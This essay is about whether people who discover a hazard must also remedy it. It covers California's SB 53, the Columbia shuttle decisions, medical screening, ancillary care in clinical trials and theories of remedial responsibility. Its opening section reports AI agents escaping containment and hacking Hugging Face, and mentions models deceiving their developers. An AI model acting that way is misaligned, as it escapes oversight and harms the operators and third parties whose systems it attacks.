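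SB 53 does little to address chronic harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Other incidents must be reported only if they involve death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants over ten years would not trigger a report. Most of the warnings in the Stochastic Parrots paper concern chronic harms like this.

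The law also did not cover an acute harm that occurred soon after the participant asked whether anyone was claiming that AI did such things. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Incidents can also go unreported because the rules are unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives uncertainty about the scope of Europe's equivalent duty as one possible reason why OpenAI did not report another incident, involving RubyGems, in May.

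OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state directed this complaint about mitigation at the company that ran the agents, and Hugging Face would have had the same complaint no matter who had noticed the attack first.

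Two days after LAist's story, the California governor's office published recommendations for tougher rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals that would require companies to report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, companies will still supply the information, but state officials will be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

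Reports without remedies can also help later lawmakers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They write that SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing more evidence. That evidence will be less useful if the law keeps missing incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

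### Who has to act when time is short

| Rule | Who has the duty | How fast | Whom to tell | Remedy required from the reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS danger messages | Master of a ship that meets a danger | No fixed number of hours | Nearby ships and coastal states | No |
| Section 8(e) | Chemical makers, importers, processors and distributors | Usually 30 days; at once in an emergency | EPA, or a national emergency line | No |
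| *Tarasoff* | Therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone | No fixed deadline | Often the victim and the police | Reasonable care to protect the victim |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority | No, though large developers owe mitigations separately |

Section 8(e) and SB 53 both set a shorter deadline for urgent dangers. The reporter of an urgent danger may also have to notify someone other than the usual official, who may be unable to respond in time. Neither law makes the reporter responsible for the remedy just because the danger is urgent. When these rules require more than a report, they do so because the person made the product, lost the container or was treating the patient.

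SOLAS contains a duty to act that depends on urgency. A master who learns from any source that people are in distress at sea must go to them with all speed if the ship is in a position to help. A ship that picks up a distress call therefore has the same duty as one whose crew spotted the lifeboat. The duty can end once another ship has reached the survivors and its master reports that they need no more help. The crew that first saw the lifeboat may well have to carry out the rescue, but only because their ship is likely to be the nearest.

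## Looking for a hazard when nothing may be done about it: Columbia and medical screening

The rules about ships, chemicals and AI models apply once somebody knows about a danger. People also have to decide whether to look for one, and they sometimes choose not to because they think they could do nothing about what they found. In January 2003, NASA managers turned down requests for pictures of the damaged space shuttle Columbia partly for this reason, and seven astronauts died. Doctors who plan screening programmes deliberately apply similar reasoning, often with good reason.

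### The requests for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had recorded it clearly. Carbon panels along the wing's front edge protected it from the heat of re-entry, so a hole in them could let hot gas into the wing.

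The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the films, made the first on 17 January. Four days later, a manager at a contractor made the second on behalf of his worried staff. The same day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, asked by email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

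Two managers contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the search on the morning of 22 January, within 90 minutes of NASA's request. She had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she never asked the engineers assessing the damage. Those engineers then discussed whether their need was "mandatory", the standard a manager had given them. They couldn't show that it was, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage might be.

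Ham told a meeting on 21 January that the foam strike didn't matter for the current mission, since there was little anyone could do about it. According to notes the Board obtained, she said the next day that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, also thought nobody could do anything about severe damage.

But managers also believed the foam was harmless. Foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, and Schomburg assured them that this strike would require only repairs after landing. The engineers analyzed the strike with a program called Crater, which predicted that the foam could go right through the tiles, but they thought it overestimated damage. Earlier engineers had tested Crater only on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. On 24 January the engineers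 reported that they had found no danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain they were.

It is therefore hard to know how much the belief that nothing could be done mattered by itself. Together, the two beliefs made the pictures seem useless, since any damage from the foam would be either minor or impossible to do anything about.

Rocha's email had suggested some partial remedies, including cooling the shuttle's structure before re-entry and limiting certain turns during descent. Managers who wanted proposals with a warning had them, but they still turned down the request. Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February.

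### Whether a rescue was possible

In the days after the accident, people who knew the shuttle in detail continued to say that nothing could have saved the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *A Damaged Shuttle, Once in Orbit, Has Nowhere to Turn* reported that rescue by a second shuttle would not have been viable. Engineers told Spaceflight Now they did not believe the next shuttle, Atlantis, could have launched before Columbia's crew ran out of the chemical that cleaned their air.

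The Board heard the same opinion from several NASA officials and told the agency to check it. NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) worked out what could have happened if managers had acted on the strike immediately.

| Date in 2003 | What happened | What the study assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Engineers notice the strike and ask for pictures | NASA learns of the strike |
| 18 January | Boeing analysts estimate the damage | NASA requests pictures, which turn out to be inconclusive |
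| 20 January | Engineers meet and agree that they need pictures | Astronauts find the hole on a spacewalk and start saving supplies |
| 22 January | NASA withdraws its request | Teams prepare Atlantis and work on a repair |
| 1 February | Columbia breaks apart | The crew waits in orbit |
| 10 to 12 February | – | Atlantis launches |
| 15 February | – | The air-cleaning chemical runs out |

The chemical was lithium hydroxide, which absorbs the carbon dioxide that people breathe out. The crew could have made it last until the morning of 15 February by changing their activity and sleep. Atlantis was due to launch on 1 March, but staff working around the clock, seven days a week, could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown it up beside Columbia, Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits, and all eleven would have come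 home in Atlantis.

The study also considered a repair in which astronauts would have stuffed a bag of metal tools into the hole, packed containers of water in front of it and let the water freeze. The ice and metal might have protected the wing long enough for the crew to bail out at 34,000 feet. NASA thought the repair was unlikely to work.

The rescue plan makes the managers' decision look worse than it was. NASA described its study as a "best-case" analysis with very little margin. Spaceflight Now reported that either plan had "virtually no chance of being executed in reality", because managers had no proof of a hole in the first few days and might have refused to launch another shuttle with the same kind of fuel tank. The Board thought a rescue conceivable only if managers had established the damage beyond doubt before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. By the time Ham stopped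 the Defense Department, it may already have been too late to send Atlantis, so Page's request five days earlier was the better opportunity.

A milder criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, is that nobody tried to find out whether a rescue was possible before saying that it wasn't. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, criticised NASA at a Senate hearing for not searching for a way to save the crew. NASA had done such a search before, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970. Nobody had a complete plan for bringing the astronauts home, but engineers devised one over the next few days, including a way to fit square lithium hydroxide canisters to a system designed for round ones.

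Looking for damage would have made sense even if a rescue seemed unlikely. If managers had put the chance of fatal damage at one in 50, and the chance of saving the crew after finding it at one in ten, pictures would have had a one in 500 chance of leading to seven lives saved. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt experiments, but that is a small loss by comparison. The pictures would not have committed NASA to risking four more people in Atlantis, because managers could have made that decision once they knew about the damage.

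The pictures would have had other uses too. Most of Ham's questions about the foam were about whether the next shuttle could fly on schedule, and evidence of what foam could do to a wing would have helped her answer them. Boeing's analysts told Schomburg that pictures would at least show what had happened if something went terribly wrong.

### Whether the crew would rather not know

Jon Harpold, who was in charge of mission operations, gave a more humane reason for not looking. Ten years later, his colleague Wayne Hale made public a conversation in which Harpold said that if the heat protection was damaged, "it's probably better not to know". He thought the astronauts would rather die unexpectedly after a happy flight than wait in orbit with no hope (MPR News, *If space shuttle is doomed, do you tell the crew?*, 2013).

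If the crew had no chance, some of them might have agreed with Harpold. But he was guessing, and they might have wanted to speak to their families or help plan a repair, which they would have had to carry out. His argument is also about what to tell the astronauts. It isn't a reason for NASA to stay ignorant, since its engineers could have studied the pictures first and then decided what to say.

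Mission control told the crew about the strike in an email on 23 January. The flight director wrote that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Why doctors want a treatment before they screen

Screening means testing people who seem well to find those who probably have a disease. In 1968 the World Health Organization published a guide to it by Max Wilson, a doctor at Britain's Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, set out ten principles, which in short are:

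- The disease is an important health problem.
- It has an accepted treatment.
- Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
- Doctors can recognise the disease before symptoms appear, or soon after.
- A suitable test exists.
- People find the test acceptable.
- Doctors understand how the disease develops.
- They agree on whom to treat.
- The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
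- Screening continues over time instead of happening once.

Wilson and Jungner called the ability to treat the disease "perhaps the most important" of these. They thought doctors should above all avoid harming patients, and alerting people to a condition when early treatment wouldn't help them could do harm. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, compared their list with several earlier ones and found that all of them included a treatment.

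One harm is anxiety. A person who feels well and learns that they have an untreatable disease may worry for years before symptoms appear, if they ever do. Testing also upsets people who don't have the disease, because it wrongly identifies some of them as ill. Wilson and Jungner gave an example in which 20 people out of 100 have anaemia. If doctors count anyone with less than 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres of blood as anaemic, they find 19 of the 20 but wrongly include 10 healthy people. If they lower the limit to 10 grams, they wrongly include only 2 but miss 5 of the 20.

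False alarms may be worth accepting when a disease is treatable. Babies with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, can suffer severe brain damage, but a special diet largely prevents it if they start early enough. Many parents will put up with a few anxious days for that protection. Without the diet, families with false alarms would still have those anxious days, and families of affected babies would gain much less from the test.

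Over-treatment can be worse than anxiety or false alarms. In South Korea, many doctors began offering ultrasound scans for thyroid cancer as an inexpensive extra at health checks. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that doctors diagnosed the disease 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, but the death rate had hardly changed. Most of the extra cancers would probably never have hurt anyone. Nearly all the patients had surgery anyway, and some suffered damage to their vocal cords or to the glands that control calcium.

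An accepted treatment, such as the one for thyroid cancer, isn't enough to justify screening. The treatment also has to do more good when doctors give it early. Wilson and Jungner thought experiments should establish this, and worried that doctors would start treating mild cases before anyone had checked. Once most doctors believed in early treatment, it would seem unethical to withhold it from half the patients in a trial, so nobody would find out whether it worked.

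Their rule therefore applies to screening offered as a service. Researchers may still look for diseases they can't yet treat, and Wilson and Jungner wanted more surveys of this kind. (What researchers owe a volunteer they find to be ill is a separate question.) In 1968 they saw little point in X-raying whole populations for lung cancer, because patients diagnosed early did hardly any better than the rest, but they still supported looking for it early in heavy smokers. In 2011 a large American trial reported that yearly scans with a newer kind of machine had cut lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers and former smokers by 20%. Researchers would not have found this out if they had stopped looking because early detection helped so little in 1968.

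One of the earlier lists of screening criteria was more permissive about screening before treatment was available. It came from a 1951 conference, and Schielen reproduces it from a 1955 paper. The list included treatment among its criteria, but it allowed screening despite a shortage of treatment facilities if the community might be willing to provide them once it saw the need. This argument is good when the missing remedy is a clinic, which a town can build, but much weaker when no treatment exists anywhere.

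### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually destroys control of movement, the ability to think and emotional stability, often starting in middle age. The child of someone with the faulty gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it. According to *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, researchers began offering a predictive test in 1986, and a more direct one replaced it after the gene was discovered in 1993. A positive result above a certain threshold means that the person will develop the disease if they live long enough. Doctors can relieve some symptoms but have no cure.

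Most people at risk don't take the test. In *22 Years of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (2016), Sheharyar Baig and colleagues estimated that 17.4% of people in the United Kingdom with a 50% risk had done so by 2014. Surveys conducted before the test existed had often found that well over half of those at risk said they would want it. People evidently find it hard to predict what they would want to know, which is another reason to distrust Harpold's guess about the astronauts.

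Uptake can be much higher when a result leads to medical care. In a Norwegian study of families with an inherited risk of melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors can catch early with regular checks, 126 of the 128 relatives offered a test accepted it (*Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma*). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because all the Norwegians had already contacted the clinic for help, while the British estimate covers everyone at risk. Still, the difference is large, and the lack of a treatment for Huntington's probably explains part of it.

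*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* reports that people who decline the Huntington's test often fear a bad result or its effect on their children, while those who take it want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. Some of those plans concern having children. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes research in which more than half of the carriers chose to have children with the help of genetic tests on embryos or during pregnancy, and 35% decided to have no more children. Although the parent's disease is still incurable, parents can use the result to avoid passing it to a child.

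Clinics try to reduce the harm by giving people time and advice. In Genoa, a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist share the counselling, and *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017) reports that 299 people applied for the test there over two decades. These people chose to come forward, so even if most of them cope well with their results, others at risk might not. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* points out that researchers know less about people who stay away, partly because these people have so little contact with health services.

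Huntington's testing is therefore compatible with Wilson and Jungner's rule. A health service would break the rule if it invited everybody at risk to take the test, but a clinic that offers the test to adults who ask for it, and lets them change their minds, leaves the decision to the people who will have to live with the result.

The treatment may also change. In September 2025 the company uniQure reported that an experimental gene therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years in 12 patients who received a high dose, compared with similar patients outside the trial. That is a very small group, and the patients already had symptoms. If a treatment works before symptoms begin, far more people will have a reason to take the test.

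### Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease has raised the same issue for many more people. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test to help diagnose it, for people aged 55 or over who already had symptoms. The test measures proteins that indicate whether a person has amyloid plaques, brain deposits typical of the disease. Doctors and patients have since been arguing about whether people without symptoms should have such tests too.

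The drug lecanemab is a partial remedy for Alzheimer's disease. In a trial of people with early symptoms, it slowed decline by about a quarter over eighteen months, but some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Treating people before they have symptoms might do more good, but a trial of a related drug, solanezumab, found no benefit for such people in 2023. Wilson and Jungner would have recognised the problem that a treatment that helps patients may not help people who have signs of a disease but no symptoms.

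A test that works well in a memory clinic can also mislead healthy people. A test might detect 90% of people with the disease and wrongly flag 10% of those without it. If 500 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease, the test correctly identifies 450 people and wrongly flags 50. If only 100 of 1,000 people in the general population have it, the test correctly identifies 90 and wrongly flags 90, so half of the people who test positive don't have the disease. Many people who do have amyloid plaques also die of something else before they develop dementia.

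People who want the test anyway may, like some people at risk of Huntington's, want to arrange their finances, choose who will make decisions for them, or join a trial. The news may also be less overwhelming than feared. Robert Green and colleagues told adult children of Alzheimer's patients whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk, and reported in 2009 that these people were no more anxious or depressed over the following year than a comparison group who weren't told. However, the participants had volunteered and received counselling, and a raised risk is less alarming than signs of the disease itself.

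It seems reasonable to allow an Alzheimer's test for an adult who asks for one, understands how often the test is wrong and has someone to discuss the result with. Routine testing of everyone over 55 would need evidence that early treatment helps. If trials show that it does, the case for screening will become much stronger.

### When the lack of a remedy is a reason not to look

NASA's managers assumed there was no remedy, whereas Wilson and Jungner wanted doctors to find out whether one existed. This is easier for doctors because chronic diseases usually leave time to run a trial before a screening programme starts. Columbia's crew had supplies for about a month, so engineers had to look for the damage and a remedy at the same time. When a danger is that urgent, people who insist on having a remedy before they look for the hazard may use up the time needed to find one.

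The two cases also differ in who could be harmed. Screening can hurt large numbers of healthy people who never asked for it, and it takes money from patients whom doctors could treat. Taking pictures of Columbia would have meant giving up some experiments and using a little of the military's time. The astronauts had the most to lose from not looking, and they had no say in the decision.

The lack of a remedy is a good reason not to look for a hazard if people have seriously searched for a remedy, nobody could use the knowledge for anything else, and looking would burden people who haven't chosen to know. If nobody has searched, it is a poor reason, because a warning can prompt someone to start. It is also a weak reason to refuse an adult who wants the information for their own purposes. The person who wants to look doesn't need to have a remedy either; Rocha could not have prepared Atlantis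 for launch, but NASA employed people who could.

It is right not to test a healthy child for Huntington's disease. Researchers have searched for decades without finding a cure, and a ten-year-old has no use for the result. International guidelines advise clinics to wait until the child is old enough to decide. Most adults at risk choose not to find out, so a parent who had the child tested would probably take away a choice the child would later have wanted.

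## Medical researchers who find disease in their volunteers

Medical researchers sometimes discover that a volunteer is seriously ill, often while studying something else. The volunteer agreed to help with the research, whereas people who go for screening want to know whether they have a disease. Many writers on research ethics think the researchers must do more than tell the volunteer about the illness. This is probably the best example of the discovery of a hazard seeming to create a duty to help with a remedy.

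*Providing Ancillary Care in Clinical Research* (Manock, Mtoro and colleagues, 2020) describes a healthy young man who joined a trial of malaria vaccines in Equatorial Guinea. Three weeks after his first injection, the lymph nodes in his neck began to swell. The injection had contained only salt water, so the vaccine had not caused the swelling. Doctors treated him for a bacterial infection, then for suspected tuberculosis and toxoplasmosis, while the swelling grew to 10 centimetres. A biopsy then showed that he had lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

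The country had no cancer specialists and no access to the drugs the volunteer needed. The trial's rules required volunteers to seek care through the health ministry if treating an unrelated illness cost more than the trial's medical budget allowed. The team thought he would probably die without treatment, so they sent him to a hospital in Bangalore, India, with his cousin and the trial's head nurse. The hospital charged $10,521, and travel, documents and living expenses came to another $36,128. He had no signs of lymphoma 32 months after his last dose.

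This was ancillary care, meaning medical care that volunteers need but that isn't required to answer the study's question or to address harm the study caused. Manock and colleagues list four levels of ancillary care that Neal Dickert and David Wendler had distinguished: giving diagnostic information, referring the person to a doctor, providing treatment and paying for treatment. Giving a diagnosis and a referral does little more than report the hazard, whereas providing or paying for treatment supplies a remedy.

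### What volunteers entrust to researchers

Leah Belsky and the philosopher Henry Richardson published an influential account of ancillary care in the *BMJ* in 2004, and Richardson developed it in his book *Moral Entanglements* (2012). They start from the reason researchers need consent. People have a right not to have strangers examine their naked bodies, take their blood or collect their medical histories, and volunteers waive part of that right when they consent.

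In *Secondary researchers' duties to return incidental findings and individual research results*, Richardson and Cho (2012) argue that this right protects people's fragile ability to make their own choices. Researchers who ask someone to waive the right take on some responsibility for what it protected. If an examination then reveals a serious illness, the researchers have a duty to help that they don't have towards equally sick people outside the study. The account is called partial entrustment because volunteers entrust only some aspects of their health to the researchers.

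On Oxford University Press's blog, Richardson compares this to borrowing a friend's car. The borrower becomes responsible for looking after the car, even if neither of them mentions it. If another driver dents it in a car park, the borrower should perhaps spend some time on the phone about the insurance. Richardson calls such an obligation a moral entanglement. Unlike a promise, it arises without people intending it.

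The comparison supports a duty to report more strongly than a duty to remedy. Suppose the borrower notices that the brakes were already badly worn. They should tell the friend, but few people would expect them to buy new brakes. A volunteer's cancer is more like the worn brakes than the dent, since it has nothing to do with the researchers' use of their permission. Richardson needs a further argument to show that researchers must treat the volunteer as well as tell him.

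Belsky and Richardson supply this by separating the scope of the duty from its strength. Its scope is limited to what comes to light through the study's procedures. In a malaria study, volunteers' dental problems would presumably fall outside it, as *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* explains. Its strength depends on five factors, which apply to the man with lymphoma as follows:

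- Vulnerability, or how badly the person would fare without help: he would probably have died.
- Dependence, or whether the person could get help elsewhere: nobody in the country could treat him.
- Engagement, or how long and close the relationship is: the study doctors had dealt with him for months.
- Gratitude, or what the researchers owe for any risk, pain or inconvenience: he had accepted injections and tests for a study that gave him only salt water.
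- Cost, in money, staff time and damage to the research: his care in India came to $46,649.

Four of the factors favour helping him, though the account has no formula for weighing them against the fifth. They also explain the brakes example. If the borrower were a mechanic, and the friend lived a hundred miles from the nearest garage and had to drive home that night, it would seem much worse for the borrower to give a warning and leave.

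The limit on scope is harder to defend. Suppose a volunteer mentions chest pains to a nurse who has seen him every week for a year. Under this limit, he has no special claim to help because no study procedure revealed the pains, but he would have one if a routine scan had shown the same heart disease. *Medical Researchers' Ancillary Care Obligations* presents a rival account that avoids the limit by basing the obligation on the relationship between researcher and volunteer.

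*Ancillary care in clinical trials* (2011), a published reply to the 2004 article, pointed out that volunteers may mistakenly believe they are entrusting researchers with their health as a whole. Richardson and Cho answer that entrustment depends only on the permission the volunteer gave, not on what anyone believes. But a man who thinks the study doctors are checking his heart may cancel an appointment with his own doctor, so researchers should tell him that they aren't checking it, even if they don't owe him a heart examination.

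Researchers might try to settle all this in advance by stating in the consent form how much care they will give. A research nurse in *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, a study of people involved in research in Malawi, thought that researchers shouldn't be obliged to provide ancillary care but should do whatever their protocol promised. Richardson raises the same possibility, and notes that studies in poor countries probably give volunteers more care than they could usually get. He answers that researchers become morally entangled with their volunteers' needs anyway. If that entanglement comes from researchers' access to volunteers, a written limit on care may not remove it. The protocol in Equatorial Guinea sent volunteers to the ministry for expensive care, but the country had no treatment to offer the man with lymphoma.

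An American court has also based a duty on the relationship between researchers and volunteers. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore compared ways of reducing the danger from lead paint in rented houses where young children lived. Two families sued, alleging that researchers had found lead hazards in their homes and failed to warn them properly. In 2001 Maryland's highest court held that the consent process could create a "special relationship" that supported such claims. Richardson and Cho think the court was struggling to articulate something like partial entrustment, though the families' claims concerned warnings rather than mitigation.

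### Rescue without a relationship

A simpler explanation is that everyone has a duty to rescue people in serious danger if they can do so without much sacrifice. A researcher who sees a volunteer having a heart attack must help, as must any passer-by. Since a warning usually takes little effort, this duty often includes telling people about hazards. Belsky and Richardson accept this duty, as *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* notes, but think researchers owe their volunteers more.

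The duty is strongest when the danger and the remedy are both clear. *A Just Standard* makes this point about brain scans. A researcher who sees something odd often can't tell whether it is dangerous or whether surgery would help, and this uncertainty makes it hard to rescue the volunteer.

The duty to rescue also does not easily justify expensive remedies. Most individuals could not spend $46,649 on a stranger without a serious sacrifice. A well-funded trial perhaps could, but it is unclear why it should spend the money on this man. Other people in Equatorial Guinea presumably had lymphoma, and the same sum might have saved more lives if spent on mosquito nets. Partial entrustment explains why he had a special claim, though people who think it unfair to favour him over his neighbours will see this as a defect of the theory. Manock and colleagues acknowledge that free care for volunteers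 alone may conflict with justice.

Other accounts depend more on what researchers can do. According to *Ancillary Care*, they should offer care to people they are especially well placed to help, up to a limit, because the trials are necessary for justice in global health. Brownsword (2007), in *The ancillary-care responsibilities of researchers*, proposes a four-stage test of placement, capacity, reasonable imposition and fair demand. Both accounts limit what researchers have to do, which matters because the most common objection to ancillary care is that it would make research unaffordable.

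### Whether research could afford it

A health official in the Malawian study said an obligation would set standards for research funding that "will be difficult to sustain". Some frontline staff feared demand would grow once volunteers learned that researchers provided care. If sponsors responded by moving trials to richer countries, the sick people who lost access to research would be no better off.

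The Equatorial Guinea trial had set aside $166,373 for the medical care of 135 volunteers, or about $1,230 each. Caring for the man with lymphoma cost about 38 times that. But if one volunteer in every 135 needed such treatment, the extra cost would be about $346 per volunteer. A sponsor with many trials could plan for that, while a small research group might face two such patients in a year and run out of money. The cost also depended on the hospital. Manock and colleagues estimated that treatment and living costs in the United States would have been about $128,500, which they thought prohibitive.

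Chronic diseases are harder to deal with. Belsky and Richardson imagined researchers who test a tuberculosis treatment and discover that some of their patients have HIV. The researchers could refer them to a clinic or start them on drugs, but the patients would need the drugs for life and the trial might end in two years. Researchers may also lack the skills. The Conversation's *Participants should get help for problems uncovered in clinical trials* points out that a dentist isn't qualified to perform gynaecological procedures. In these cases it makes more sense for researchers to help patients get care from a lasting health service than to provide it themselves.

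Some studies treat acute and chronic illness differently. *Ethical Challenges and Lessons Learned During the Clinical Development* reports that the sponsors of a meningitis vaccine paid for immediate treatment of any acute illness that staff diagnosed, whether or not the trial had caused it. They regarded this as a moral obligation, though not a legal one. In Mali, by contrast, researchers waited nine months to treat children they had found to have symptomless schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm disease that usually does its damage over decades. *Antigen-Specific B Memory Cell Responses to Plasmodium falciparum Malaria Antigens* explains that a child who took the drug while the parasite was still spreading could easily catch it again, and that the researchers had consulted experts and ethics boards about the delay.

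Other researchers do less for illnesses they weren't studying. In a survey of parasites in Gabon, *Community surveys of the prevalence, distribution, and coinfection*, the study doctor treated the worm infections and malaria the team was looking for and wrote prescriptions for other infections. Under the protocol for a malaria test, *Phase 3 evaluation of an innovative simple molecular test*, staff who notice a different parasite on a slide should inform the patient's clinician.

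Official guidance isn't consistent either. In 2021 CIOMS, an international body that publishes research guidelines, became the first to clearly call ancillary care an obligation, according to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*. The International Council for Harmonisation's guideline on good clinical practice, which many countries' regulators follow, requires less. Under its January 2025 revision, investigators should ensure care for trial-related harm, but need only tell volunteers if they need care for other illnesses.

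### Miller on who must put things right

The political philosopher David Miller discussed the general problem in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001). When people are in a bad situation, someone may have a special obligation to put it right, which Miller calls remedial responsibility. He thought several kinds of connection could determine who has it.

A road accident shows how they differ. A driver whose brakes fail without warning hits a cyclist. The driver caused the injury, but the mechanic who skipped the brake inspection was at fault, not the driver. A doctor in the next car is the person most able to help. The club members riding with the cyclist share a community with her. According to the Carnegie Council's review, Miller's 2007 book added people who benefit from the bad situation.

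Miller offered no fixed ranking of these connections. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, the philosopher Thom Brooks quotes him as saying that "there is no algorithm" and that people must rely on their intuitions about how much each connection matters. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that under this theory, states that caused suffering abroad may escape responsibility for it. A remedy can involve more than one job, which partly answers the objection. The doctor should treat the cyclist because the mechanic can't, but the mechanic can pay for the treatment afterwards.

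Ability to help is also hard to define. Miller noted that the strongest swimmer on a beach may be terrified of a rescue, so people have to weigh effectiveness against the burden on the rescuer. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, replies that the burden has nothing to do with capacity. Someone who would ruin their work clothes by swimming out to a drowning child is just as able to save the child as someone in a swimsuit. That seems right about the meaning of "capacity", but a burden much greater than ruined clothes can still be a reason to ask somebody else.

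Nobody caused the volunteer's lymphoma or was at fault for it. His government had a community tie to him, but its health service could not treat him. The trial's staff had the money and contacts to get him to Bangalore. On Miller's account, that ability is probably the main reason they were responsible for helping him.

### What discovery adds

Discovering a bad situation isn't one of Miller's grounds, or one of those Collins (2016) names in *Distributing States' Duties*, although she separates causing a situation from being to blame for it and includes benefit. This seems right, since two doctors with the same skills and the same patient would have much the same duties, whichever of them noticed the lump first. But discovery can still affect who is able to help, who is at fault and whom others depend on.

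If a finder is the only person who knows about a danger, that is a strong reason for a duty to report it but a weak reason for a duty to remedy it. Nobody else can help until the finder speaks, but unlike strong swimming, knowledge can be passed on in a minute. Once the finder has told someone who is able to act, the finder may be no better placed to help than anyone else.

The exception is a finder who, after telling everyone, is still the one most able to help. The trial team could have told the man, his family and the ministry about the lymphoma, but none of them could have treated it. A finder must also tell someone who can use the information, and the country had no cancer specialists to refer him to.

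Someone who finds a hazard and says nothing can be at fault. A shopper who sees a puddle and stays silent shares some of the blame if the next shopper slips, even though the first shopper didn't spill it. The first shopper can avoid that blame by telling a cashier.

Finders can also take on more responsibility by leading others to rely on them. If a researcher tells a volunteer "we'll look after this", the volunteer may stop looking for other help, and if the researcher then does nothing, he has left the volunteer worse off. Similarly, if an engineer reports a fault and promises to fix it, colleagues will probably leave it alone. In both cases the duty to provide a remedy comes from the promise and the reliance on it. A finder who doesn't intend to provide a remedy should say so clearly, so that somebody else can start work on one.

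### The outside critic

An outside critic of a language model usually has few of the connections that Miller describes. The table compares the critic with the company that makes the model and a researcher who works there.

| Ground for a duty to remedy | Company | Researcher inside it | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | Yes, at least in part | Only if they helped build or release the model | No |
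| At fault | If it knew or should have known | If they hid or ignored the danger | Only if they kept a serious danger secret |
| Benefits | Revenue | Salary | Usually little |
| Able to help | Can change or withdraw the model | Can examine it and test changes | Can publish and persuade |
| Permission from users | Yes | Passed on by the company | None |

The best argument for expecting more from the critic is that some critics are experts. Bender knows a great deal about language and could probably help design a better system. But many other people have relevant expertise, including the company's own staff, who can also see the training data. As one of thousands of people who could help, she has at most a small share of the responsibility, and speaking up doesn't increase it.

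A critic's expertise makes it reasonable to ask them to mention any fix they already know of. Even the ordinary duty to rescue would support this, since mentioning a fix takes only a sentence.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2005) discussed clothes from sweatshops, where people work long hours in dangerous conditions for very low pay. Factory owners who break the law are to blame, but they also face pressure from exporters, who face pressure from famous brands. A court couldn't connect a shopper who buys a shirt to any particular worker's injury. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to the process, including the shopper, still shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame, and that people with more power to influence the process have more responsibility.

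If Young is right, a critic who uses language models shares some responsibility for the industry's harms, and so does the person who asks the critic for a solution, if they use the models too. They are responsible because they take part in the process, regardless of who identified the harm. Young thought people could meet this responsibility only by acting together, for instance by persuading others that a wrong is unacceptable and that they can change the rules that allow it. Public criticism can be part of that, so on her account a critic who publishes a well-supported warning has already begun to contribute to a remedy.

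Young also thought that victims shared the responsibility, because sweatshop workers know the most about their conditions and have the strongest interest in improving them. This sounds like the unpaid repair work that Birhane and Raji complained about. But Young added that workers often can't make those improvements without support from people with more power, so a company couldn't use her argument to leave the repairs to its users.

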